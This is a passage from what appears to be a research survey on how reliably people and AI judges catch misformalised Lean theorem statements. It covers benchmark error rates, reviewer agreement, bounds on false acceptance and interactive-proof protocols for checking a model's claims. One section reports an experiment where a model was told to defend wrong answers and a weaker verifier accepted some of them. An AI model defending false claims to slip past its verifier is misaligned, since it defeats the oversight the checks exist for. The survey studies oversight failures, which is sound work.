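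Under the paper's definition, the theorem means that no program can give a correct yes or no for every possible text. It implies very little for a person reading one statement. It gives no estimate of how often people or models go wrong, and no reason to trust one over the other, since people don't have a method that works for every e either. Most of the faults in the benchmarks have nothing to do with undecidable questions. People miss them because they don't know Lean's conventions or have too much to read.

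Bastounis and colleagues show that a model could translate the case x₁ + x₂ − n into Lean code that compiles, even though n_e doesn't exist. The code uses Mathlib's function `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers. If the set is empty, it returns 0 by default, much as Lean gives a default value for division by zero. Lean therefore sets n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and the algebra still works. When an informal statement mentions "the least" or "the inverse" of something, the person checking the formal version should make sure it proves or assumes that this object exists.

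## How often reviewed statements turn out to be wrong

Proposition 3.1 guarantees the result of Le Duc and Liberti's protocol only if the person comparing the two statements never misses a fault. Several teams have measured what share of formal statements are still faulty after some kind of check, and their figures range from about 4% to about 40%.

These figures depend on the quality of the drafts as well as on the reader. Suppose a reader checks 100 drafts and somebody corrects every error the reader finds. Five wrong statements remain if 20 drafts were wrong and the reader caught 15, but also if six were wrong and the reader caught one. The reader caught 75% of the errors in the first case and 17% in the second, but someone who saw only the finished statements couldn't tell the difference.

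### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that careful reviewers miss errors. It presents AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 formal statements for AI systems to prove. Each formalises the main result of a paper published since 2020 in the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics.

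The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months. They first read all 207 papers from the period, rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean, and started with the easiest. For 36 of the 50, Mathlib already had every definition they needed. After writing each statement, they reviewed it in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, and misreadings of the paper. The team included specialists in a range of fields who had used Lean before, and they wrote to a paper's authors when they weren't sure what a theorem meant.

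Only then did they bring in AI. Claude Fable 5 audited every file, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and then Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked for subtle errors in the statement and its definitions, and suggested testing special cases or looking for an easy proof or disproof. The researchers checked the findings themselves. The results were:

- For 32 papers, the audits turned up nothing of mathematical significance.
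- For 7 papers, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it.
- For 11 papers, the team's own formalisation contained a mistake.

So at least 22% of the statements were wrong after specialists had written and reviewed them.

The reviewers weren't rushed, they knew both Lean and the mathematics, and the statements were among the easiest in the journal, so the usual explanations for mistakes don't apply. The main gap in the evidence is that Browning and colleagues don't describe the 11 mistakes, which makes it hard to tell how serious they were. Most of the reviewers also seem to have come from the team that wrote the statements, and an outsider might have caught more mistakes.

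The 22% is a lower bound because it includes only mistakes that an AI noticed and the team confirmed, not any that all three audits missed. By 2 October 2026, 40 of the 50 statements had accepted formal proofs, mostly by AI systems. A proof shows that a statement is true, but it may still be weaker than intended. The team reports no further mistakes since the release, which is fairly reassuring. The sample leaves out the hardest theorems, whose statements need many new definitions and would probably contain more mistakes.

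The slips in the published papers were mostly trivial. One theorem, about random polynomials of degree n, is false for n = 2. Another gives some multiple of log ℓ as an upper bound for a number strictly between 0 and 1, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. A mathematician can overlook such errors without harm, but copying the theorems into Lean produces false statements.

Browning and colleagues list the slips they know of, which occurred in nine papers. The human reviewers caught the slips in two of them, a "least" that should have been "greatest" and a missing condition that certain sets be measurable. They missed the slips in the other seven, although they were looking for missing hypotheses, among other things.

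No such comparison is possible for the team's own mistakes, because the 11 are the ones the reviewers missed, and nobody reports how many others they corrected.

### Twenty papers formalised by agents

AI systems now write most formal statements, and a reader has fewer errors to catch if the drafts are good. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a whole research paper into a Lean project. One agent writes each formal statement and a second compares it with the paper. If the statement doesn't match the paper, a third agent repairs it and the second checks it again. Other agents then prove the results.

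The researchers ran the system on 20 papers in mathematical optimisation, using a version of GPT-5.6. All 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`. Four optimisation experts with experience of large Lean projects then compared the formal statements with the papers. Each expert reviewed five papers and then went over five that a colleague had reviewed, so two people examined every paper.

The experts judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. All 21 discrepancies were in code that Lean had accepted and that contained no placeholders.

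The total seems slightly off. The item counts that Bai and colleagues give for the individual papers add up to 497, which would make 24 discrepancies. The project has 494 Lean files, so somebody probably subtracted from that number instead. Either way, a little under 5% of the items were unfaithful.

The unfaithful items were spread unevenly across the papers. Thirteen papers had none, while two had six each. An item picked at random from the collection has about a 5% chance of being unfaithful, but a paper picked at random has a 35% chance of containing at least one unfaithful item.

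One of the failures involved a remark in one of the papers that a moving point converges strongly to a limit if a certain function has the "Kadec–Klee property". The formal version assumes the Kadec–Klee property and concludes the same property, so its proof is just `id`. The moving point doesn't appear in it. The checking agent had passed this statement, and only the human experts objected.

The error rates of 5% for agents and 22% for the *Annals* team do not show that agents write better statements. The *Paper2Lean* items include many small definitions and lemmas from a single field. More importantly, people did the final audit for *Paper2Lean*, whereas AI did it for AnnalsChallenge, after people had already checked the statements. The *Annals* reviewers missed 11 mistakes in 50 statements, so the optimisation experts probably missed some too. The 5% is therefore also a lower bound, and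 an AI audit of the same 20 projects might raise it.

Other projects report the same problem but don't count how often it occurs. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes AI-assisted formalisation of research in economics and computation, says that errors in matching statements to the papers are the most common problem so far.

### An old benchmark with many errors

The highest figure comes from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition and textbook problems. Researchers had used it to test provers since 2021. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked every problem and reported in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that about 40% of the formal statements contained an error.

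Their more detailed counts list 16 statements as unprovable, 88 as "simplified", and 81 as "excessively simplified". The total is 185, or 38%, which is presumably the "approximately 40%". More than nine in ten of these errors made the problem easier.

This helps explain why so many wrong statements survived for years, since people have no reason to recheck a statement once its proof succeeds. An earlier team had already repaired five unprovable statements.

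However, the 40% depends on a strict standard. Ospanov and colleagues wanted each formal problem to be as hard as the original, which is sensible for a benchmark but goes beyond requiring the same meaning. They count a statement as simplified because it writes log₂ 80 as log 80 / log 2, although Mathlib defines logarithms to base 2 this way. Even one of their examples of excessive simplification looks faithful. The problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version describes the points by coordinates, and the corrected version uses sets of points in the plane.

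Other statements really are too weak. One problem asks for the maximum of an expression, but the Lean version requires a proof only that the expression is never more than 112. That bound would still hold if the maximum were 100.

The audit doesn't separate these two kinds of simplification, so the share of statements whose meaning differs from the original could be anywhere from about 3% (counting only the unprovable ones) to 38%.

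### Why 511 fixes don't give an error rate

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's growing collection of formal statements, most of them from research mathematics. People who know both Lean and the relevant field must review every contribution. According to Browning and colleagues, by 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations.

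Dividing one number by the other gives 14%, but this isn't an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and a fix to a shared definition can repair many statements at once. Some fixes correct the informal source, for instance when it omitted a condition that everyone took for granted. The count also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, and contributors keep adding statements that people have had little time to examine.

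The share of statements found to be wrong in the *Formal Conjectures* collection is 4% or 14%, depending on who counts and what they count. The paper itself reports 291 fixed misformalisations among 7,559 statements, or about 4%. That total includes nearly 3,000 supporting statements, many of them simple tests that check whether a definition behaves as expected.

The fixes show that hundreds of faulty statements got past qualified reviewers. In at least 83% of the 291 cases, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and the mistake arose in translation.

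Many of the faults came to light because AI provers regularly try to prove or refute everything in the collection. When people look through the results, they mostly find misformalisations. This works well for faults that make a conjecture easy to settle, but a misformalised conjecture that is as hard as the real one can stay in the collection indefinitely.

### How far reviewers agree

Counting faulty statements requires people to agree on which ones are faulty. *Beyond Compilation* tested that agreement with four reviewers who had graduate training in mathematics or computer science. They compared university textbook statements with Lean versions written by AI and scored each version from 0 to 10, where 9 or more meant faithful.

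Three of the four scored the same two batches. The first contained 67 statements that compiled but that at least one of two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rejected. The second contained the translations that Harmonic's Aristotle produced for 59 randomly chosen textbook statements. The reviewers accepted these shares:

| Reviewer | Statements the model judges had rejected | Random sample |
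|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 22 of 67 (33%) | 36 of 58 (62%) |
| Reviewer 3 | 18 of 67 (27%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |
| Reviewer 4 | 8 of 62 (13%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

Reviewer 2 was the most lenient on the first batch and the strictest on the second, so adjusting scores for each reviewer's strictness wouldn't be enough.

On the random sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the statements. On 69 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed on only 70% to 75%. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two people who both reject most statements will often agree anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For these 69 statements it was between 0.12 and 0.27. Some disagreement is to be expected, since these were the doubtful cases.

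Some disagreements were about standards. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that the map sending x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism, meaning it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because Mathlib defines the map as a homomorphism. The reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6 because they disagreed about whether a property that comes with the definition counts as stated.

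In other cases, somebody missed a real error. In another exercise, the claim is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the hypotheses without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. Two reviewers spotted this and gave the statement 5 and 2, but the third reviewer and Gemini both gave it 10.

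The model judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. On the random sample, their joint verdict matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases (92%). When two reviewers agreed, the models gave the same verdict 93% to 96% of the time, and the third reviewer did so 80% to 98% of the time.

But a verdict can be wrong even when most reviewers agree. Both models and two of the three reviewers accepted a statement about infinite series that assumed absolute convergence, which the textbook didn't. A later check in Lean exposed the difference. Across the two batches, the majority accepted 60 statements, and checks in Lean have shown that at least three of them are unfaithful. There may be more, because nobody checked all 60 this way.

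### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Knowing how likely a single reader is to miss a single fault would help in judging a final-check design, but there seems to be no controlled study of this. Even *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool built specifically for people who review Lean statements, tests it on library revisions, labelled statements, and AI agents, but not on human readers.

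Such a study would start from statements known to be faithful and plant one fault in some of them. Readers would judge each statement without knowing which had been changed. The researchers could count how many faults readers missed and how many unchanged statements they wrongly flagged. They could vary the length of the definitions, the kind of fault, and how well the readers know Lean.

Until somebody does this, the nearest substitutes are rough:

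- In the first batch of *Beyond Compilation*, the majority accepted 13 statements and rejected 54. Reviewer 2 accepted 22, so at least 9 of those must be among the 54, which is a miss rate of 17% or more by the majority's standard. For Reviewer 3 the same calculation gives at least 9%.
- The LeanSide students, who had the easier task of comparing English with English, failed to notice about 17% of the unfaithful translations.
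- The *Annals* reviewers missed the slips in seven of the nine papers known to have them, or 78%.

These numbers are too far apart to average. They measure different readers on different faults, and each relies on an imperfect standard for what counts as a fault. For the first number, that standard is a majority vote that includes the reviewer's own, which makes the reviewer look more accurate. I would be wary of any calculation that assumes a miss rate below 10%, at least for research-level statements.

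False rejections are just as poorly measured. On the random sample, Reviewer 2 rejected 22 statements and the majority rejected only 12, so Reviewer 2 rejected at least ten that the majority considered faithful.

Teams that already use two reviewers could estimate how many faults both missed, with almost no extra work, by recording which faults each reviewer found. Suppose the first reviewer finds 16 faults and the second, working independently, finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second reviewer has then caught 12 of the first reviewer's 16, or 75%. If that rate holds for all the faults, there were about 20 in total, one of which neither reviewer found. This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everybody to see. Bai and colleagues had two experts look at every paper but report only the combined result.

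## Guarantees when the human checker makes mistakes

Proposition 3.1 assumes that the human checker makes no errors. Without that assumption, the chance that a final check accepts a faulty proof still has an upper limit, but the limit depends on how often people miss faults. The same is true of a co-pilot inside Lean, where the person's involvement can help or hurt.

### What one reader can guarantee

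A final check can accept a wrong result in only two ways. Either the formal statement is unfaithful and the person approves it anyway, or the statement is faithful but the kernel accepts an invalid proof. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore at most the sum of two chances:

P(false acceptance) ≤ P(the person misses an unfaithful statement) + P(the kernel accepts an invalid proof)

This holds even if the two errors tend to occur together. The kernel adds very little risk unless someone deliberately attacks it, so nearly all the risk comes from the human checker.

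Three rates determine how large that risk is. Let q be the share of submitted statements that are unfaithful, m the miss rate (the share of unfaithful statements the person approves) and a the false-alarm rate (the share of faithful statements the person rejects). If the kernel never errs, the share of accepted results that are unfaithful is

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

The numerator is the proportion of submissions that are unfaithful but approved, and the denominator is the proportion of all submissions that are approved. With the invented values q = 0.2, m = 0.25 and a = 0.1, 200 of 1,000 submissions are unfaithful, and the person approves 50 of them. The other 800 are faithful, and the person approves 720. So 50 of the 770 approved submissions, or 6.5%, are unfaithful.

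Improving the drafts helps as much as improving the reader. If only 5% of submissions are unfaithful, 1.4% of the results the same reader accepts will be unfaithful.

Running Lean before the person reads anything can lower or raise q. Suppose half of the unfaithful statements are false and so unprovable, and the other half are too weak, so models prove 90% of them. If models also prove 90% of the faithful statements, the unfaithful share among proved statements falls from 20% to 11%. But if the faithful statements are hard research problems and models prove only 30% of them, the share rises to 27%. A proof of a famous open problem therefore deserves a more careful reading than a proof of a textbook exercise, even if the same model wrote both statements.

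Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, measured all three rates for several automated checkers. One of their test sets has 471 Lean statements about special functions, 182 correct and 289 incorrect, including some with planted errors.

| Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Share of accepted statements that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 17.6% | 15.7% |
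| Mei and Douglas's method, which adds mechanical tests to AI judges | 1.7% | 45.1% | 4.8% |
| FormalAlign, a model trained for this task | 11.1% | 75.8% | 42.1% |

FormalAlign misses only slightly more errors than GPT-5.5, but the statements it accepts are far less likely to be correct. It rejects so many correct statements that incorrect ones make up a large part of those it accepts.

The 15.7% for GPT-5.5 also depends on the test set, where 61% of the statements are incorrect. If only 5% were incorrect and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the share would be 0.6%. That assumes the judge finds natural errors as easily as the ones in this set, which is doubtful, because miss rates vary a lot with the material. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026), one AI judge missed 73% of the errors in a set of university-level problems and 10% in a set of competition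 problems, so a miss rate from one project is a poor guide to the next.

### When rejected statements come back

*Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalising whole documents, calls the two kinds of error "far from symmetric", because a false alarm requires only one more round of formalisation. This is right for a single statement, and it is a good reason to reject when in doubt.

But each extra round also gives the person another chance to accept an unfaithful statement. Suppose the model redrafts every rejected statement until the person accepts it, and each new draft has the same 20% chance of being unfaithful. In every round, 6.5% of the accepted statements are unfaithful, and the person eventually accepts a statement for all 1,000 theorems. So 65 theorems end up with an unfaithful statement, compared with 50 if the person had checked once and discarded the rejects.

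The risk is much higher for some theorems. If a model gets the same definition wrong in every draft, a reader who misses a quarter of faults will approve one of the first five drafts 76% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, since a reader who has found the fault once will probably look for it again. Still, anyone who reports a final check should say how many drafts the reader checked before approving one.

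Xu and colleagues prove a related result about loops in which AI judges send drafts back for revision. A correct first draft can become incorrect only if a judge wrongly rejects it, because the model doesn't revise accepted drafts. In a sample they annotated by hand, revision fixed 16% of the problems in a set of everyday reasoning tasks and broke 8%. It broke none in the two sets of Lean problems, so the risk of spoiling a correct draft may be small in mathematics, at least when the model revises only what the judge has criticised.

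### Two readers

One remedy is to add a second reader and require both to accept. If the two err independently, they both miss a fault with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, and both approve a faithful statement with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The unfaithful share of accepted results drops from 6.5% to 1.9%, but the pair rejects 19% of faithful statements, compared with 10% for one reader.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the two readers always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the share stays at 6.5%. Real pairs probably fall between these two cases, even if the readers never talk to each other, because some faults are hard for anyone to find.

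Suppose half of all faults are easy, so that each reader misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 45%. Each reader's overall miss rate is still 25%. But both readers miss about 20% of the hard faults and almost none of the easy ones, which comes to 10.25% of all faults, well above the 6.25% that independence would give. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, gives the general formula, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability. The chance that both readers miss a fault is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if they tend to miss the same faults. In this example the covariance is 0.04.

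The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of the faults involve Lean's conventions and half involve the mathematics. A Lean expert misses 5% of the Lean faults and 45% of the mathematical ones, while a specialist in the field does the reverse. Each still misses 25% of the faults overall, but together they miss only 2.25%.

| Two readers who must both accept | Faults both miss | Unfaithful share of accepted results |
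|---|---|---|
| They always err together | 25% | 6.5% |
| They find the same faults hard | 10.25% | 3.1% |
| They err independently | 6.25% | 1.9% |
| Each is strong where the other is weak | 2.25% | 0.7% |

All eight readers in this table are equally good on their own. In the last three rows, the readers' false alarms are independent. Here, choosing a second reader with different expertise helps more than making both readers moderately better.

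There is good evidence that people who work separately make the same mistakes. In 1984, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task. The researchers then ran each program on a million test cases, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this because people tend to slip in the same places, such as boundary conditions. Many misformalisations are slips of this kind, such as forgetting that n can be 0.

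Two otherwise different checks can also make the same mistake if they share a source. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a check of published satellite figures in which two programs, written in different languages, each computed every figure. The programs agreed on seven counts, but three of these were wrong, one of them more than four times too high. Both programs used the same list of status codes, made by somebody who had misread the codes. Similarly, if two people judge a Lean definition by the same explanatory comment and the comment is wrong, they will probably agree with each other and both be wrong.

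AI models can't be counted on as independent readers either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The study used ambiguous everyday sentences and older models, so the figures may not carry over to Lean, but nine approvals from AI judges are clearly much weaker evidence than they seem.

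### Looking at the same statement many times

A co-pilot user may see a formal statement dozens of times while developing the proof. If the user had an independent one-in-four chance of missing a fault at each look, about one fault in a thousand would go unnoticed after five looks. That would make co-pilots far safer than a single final check.

But the same person brings the same knowledge to every look. Ilin, for example, read `⊤` as "smooth" for ten days when it meant "analytic" in Mathlib. Suppose that a fifth of all faults involve conventions the user has never heard of and so can't see, and that the user misses one in sixteen of the rest on each look. The user still misses 25% of faults after one look, and 20% after either five or fifty. With the earlier values for q and a, rereading lowers the unfaithful share of accepted results only from 6.5% to 5.3%.

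A check helps when it gives the human new information, such as an oddly easy proof of a lemma about the definition. If an agent edits the statement, only checks made after the last edit count.

Working with the model can also make the user a worse judge of its output. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a model's verdict before forming a view no longer errs independently of the model. To measure this effect, Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the model's own flaws and flaws planted by someone else. If a co-pilot user misses 50% of the model's flaws but only 25% of the planted ones, an estimate based on planted flaws would understate the user's miss rate on the model's flaws by a factor of 2.

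So a co-pilot may lower q, because the person corrects the statement early, but raise m, because the person has got used to it. If q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 but m rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the unfaithful share of accepted results is 5.8%, close to the 6.5% for a single final check. If an outsider with a miss rate of 25% then reads the finished statement, and errs independently of the user, the share falls to 1.7%. This is a reason to add a final check to a co-pilot, although these numbers are also invented and nobody has measured the real ones for either design.

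Errors add up much faster if the co-pilot works in ordinary language and no kernel checks the steps. If a proof has 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the reader misses a quarter of the wrong steps, there is a 22% chance that at least one wrong step goes unnoticed.

### Questioning a model through small checks

Le Duc and Liberti noticed that the exchange between their GPT-5 provers and verifiers resembles an interactive proof, a computer science concept in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover until it is safe to believe a claim. They left it as an analogy, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out the mathematics for a long argument whose verifier is a fallible person with limited time.

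Their main example is a conference schedule. A model claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can't check everything, so the organiser draws one requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The model has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. The protocol runs like this:

1. The person fixes the claim, the highest acceptable chance δ of accepting it if it is false, and a maximum number of rounds.
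2. The model states its case.
3. The person asks for a detail, the model supplies it, and the person checks it.
4. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim.
5. If the check passes, the person adds to a running total of evidence. The person accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and otherwise asks for another detail.
6. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

The person may also ask questions just to understand the argument. These use up rounds but don't count as evidence.

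Let f be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a botched check, so its overall chance of passing is at most 1 − c(1 − f). The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this bound. If f = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.55, so each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.8. With δ = 5%, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes six passes.

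The first theorem is that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model does. When a claim is false, each check either fails and reduces the evidence to zero, or passes and multiplies it by a factor small enough that the evidence does not grow on average. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair or unfavourable games, and who therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The model can't improve these odds by lying or by adapting its answers to earlier questions, as long as f and c hold in every round.

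The second theorem covers true claims and assumes the model is honest. Let r be the lowest chance that the model gives an adequate answer. If n passes are enough to reach the threshold and n rounds fit in the budget, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (rc)ⁿ. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, and r and c may differ from round to round.

δ takes the place of the miss rate m in the earlier formula, so the share of accepted claims that are false need not equal δ and still depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If δ is 5% and the person accepts 90% of the true claims, about 1.4% of the accepted claims are false when a fifth of all claims are false, and about 18% when four fifths are.

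### The price of more checks

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives the checker another chance to reject a true one. If a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, it passes five in a row only 77% of the time.

Random checks can also be very inefficient. Suppose one of 20 schedule entries is wrong and the organiser checks one entry at random each time, possibly repeating some. If the organiser makes no mistakes, each check finds the error with probability 1/20, so it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 entries once would be certain to find it. If the organiser instead had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct entry at each check, a perfect schedule would pass all 59 checks only about 5% of the time.

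In a more extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser checks a ten-session schedule that has 100 requirements, and carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. To keep false acceptance below 5%, the schedule must pass 332 checks. If only a fifth of the questions are random draws and the rest follow up on whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding anything. With a budget of 20 rounds, the organiser would reject every schedule, good or bad.

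The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. In one of the paper's examples, any number from 2 to 11 satisfies both limits. In others, the minimum is above the maximum, so no number of checks satisfies both.

### Five small checks against one large one

Splitting a review into small checks can still be better than doing one large check. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs a matrix C as the product of two 20 × 20 matrices A and B. The person checking C wants to accept an incorrect product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

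The large check is to multiply A and B and compare the result with C. If done correctly, it shows whether AB equals C. But the check is demanding, and the example assumes that the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The probability of false acceptance could therefore be as high as 6.2%, which is over the limit.

The small check is an old method by Freivalds. The person picks a random list t of zeros and ones and asks the model for Bt, A(Bt) and Ct, which are much easier to compute than AB. A(Bt) and Ct are always equal if AB = C, and otherwise they differ for at least half of all possible t.

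For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but suppose the model's answer C has rows (2, 1) and (4, 5). With t = (1, 1), A(Bt) is (3, 7) but Ct is (3, 9), so the check exposes the error. With t = (1, 0), both are (2, 4) and the error stays hidden. Two of the four possible choices of t expose it. Similarly, for larger matrices, if an entry in column k is wrong, switching the kth element of t between 0 and 1 changes the difference between A(Bt) and Ct, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

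Each small check is weaker than the large one, since it misses a wrong product up to half the time. But the misses multiply, while a single large check can never be more reliable than the person who carries it out. With the values that Zhang and colleagues assume, and the same total effort for every review, the guarantees are:

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
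|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Two full multiplications | 0.4% | 88.0% | No |
| Four small checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six small checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |

For n equal checks, (1 − c(1 − f))ⁿ must be at most the limit on false acceptance, and (rc)ⁿ must be at least the target for true acceptance. A single large check must meet the same conditions with n = 1. For five small checks to work here, the person must get each one right about 98.9% of the time, while the large check would need only 95%. The small checks therefore have to be much easier than the large one, and splitting a hard task into five that are almost as hard makes the conditions harder to meet.

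The example is fragile. It works with only one number of small checks, and it assumes how difficult the large check is. If the large check were half as difficult, the person would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones, which is better than the small checks on true claims and almost as good on false ones. The example also favors splitting, because each small check gets only a fifth of the total effort, but the assumed formula gives no extra reliability for effort beyond that. A tired person might well do worse on five small checks than on one large one.

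### What carries over to theorems

Nobody needs to sample the steps of a Lean proof, because the kernel checks all of them. Sampling could help only a little with a proof in ordinary language. If one step of a 50-step proof is wrong, even a reader who always recognises a bad step would need 149 random draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so reading all 50 steps once is quicker. Freivalds's trick works much better because at least half of the possible checks expose a wrong matrix product, however small the error, whereas only one check in 50 would expose the wrong step in this proof.

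Checking the formal statement is a bigger problem. The theorems need a known chance that each check exposes an error, and there isn't one for comparing a formal statement with its meaning. For example, a reader could test the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero by choosing random values of a, b and c from 0 to 100 and asking whether the formal and informal statements agree about them. They disagree for only 201 of the 1,030,301 possible choices, so the reader would need about 15,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, and more with a larger range. Someone who thinks of trying zero will find the fault at once, but whether they think of it depends on what they know, and that has no known probability.

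A long formal statement can be split into its definitions and its final line, and if the statement is unfaithful, at least one of those parts must be too. This resembles the schedule, where every conflict breaks at least one requirement. But to check a schedule, the organiser only has to compare two times, and it is clear what doing that correctly means. To check a definition, the reader has to know what its author meant and how Lean will interpret it. The number c would have to be a lower limit on how reliably people do this, and it could be zero for a convention the reader has never met. Splitting also makes false alarms more likely. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of faithful definitions would have a 41% chance of objecting to at least one of the 26 sporadic groups' definitions, even if all of them were faithful.

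Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that checking a formal object doesn't show that it represents the original claim. They also require c to hold in every round against any model, including one that answers truthfully but in a way that makes the check harder, so an average success rate from an experiment wouldn't be enough. Their guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. A model that revises its statement after every rejection starts a new review each time, and the chances of a false acceptance add up as they do with repeated drafts.

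The experiments in the paper don't fill the gap, because no people took part. One language model defended an answer and another questioned it. The questioner didn't use the prescribed checks or the evidence threshold, so the results don't test the theorems. Many of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (2026), which warns that a language model may not meet the conditions for a reliable verifier when a question is near the limit of its ability.

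Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet kept its answer. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. In two further tests on the science questions, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it in 6% and 9% of the runs. A pair of stronger models did better on the harder questions, accepting 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

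The little evidence about people isn't encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the bad arguments, but they often disagreed about single steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which people with the same tools and total time would review a claim in one large check, in small checks with all the evidence provided, or in small checks where they have to ask the model for evidence. This would show whether small checks help people and whether questioning the model helps more than being given the evidence.

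## Tests and staged reviews that help the human checker

Before a person judges a formal statement, models and ordinary programs can test it and point out what looks wrong. This gives the person an option between reading the statement once without help and working with a model for weeks. Mei and Douglas combine several such tests in a project to put the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference, into Lean. The library has 8,833 numbered equations, too many for anyone to check with equal care, so people look mainly at the statements that fail a test.

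### Back-translation

In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English and another compares the English with the source. In Mei and Douglas's version, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates and GPT-5.5 judges the result. The translator sees the theorem and every definition it uses, but no comments, because a comment describes what its author meant to write and the translator may repeat it instead of translating the code.

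One of the library's equations is the reflection formula Γ(s)Γ(1−s) = π/sin(πs), which holds for every complex number s that isn't an integer. (The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.) The translator returns the formula with a list of its variables, conditions and symbols. The judge compares this with the source and with a separate list of conditions that the source states earlier and doesn't repeat. GPT-5.5 also compares the Lean statement with the source without the English version.

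*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to audit three AI-written formalisations of textbooks, including the paper's own. In that one, the direct judge found 42% of the statements unfaithful and back-translation found 40%, but the two methods agreed on only 73% of the individual statements. Two of the researchers then regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had rejected a faithful definition because it didn't recognise a Mathlib convention.

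Many of the real faults were easy to describe in English. A textbook theorem about n × n matrices for every n had become seven Lean theorems, for n = 1 to 7. Other statements left out part of a definition or added a hypothesis. Someone who can't read Lean could spot these faults in a good back-translation, but they would have to trust the translator. If it writes "minus" for subtraction of natural numbers, the reader won't see that Lean returns 0 when the result would be negative.

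### Numerical tests

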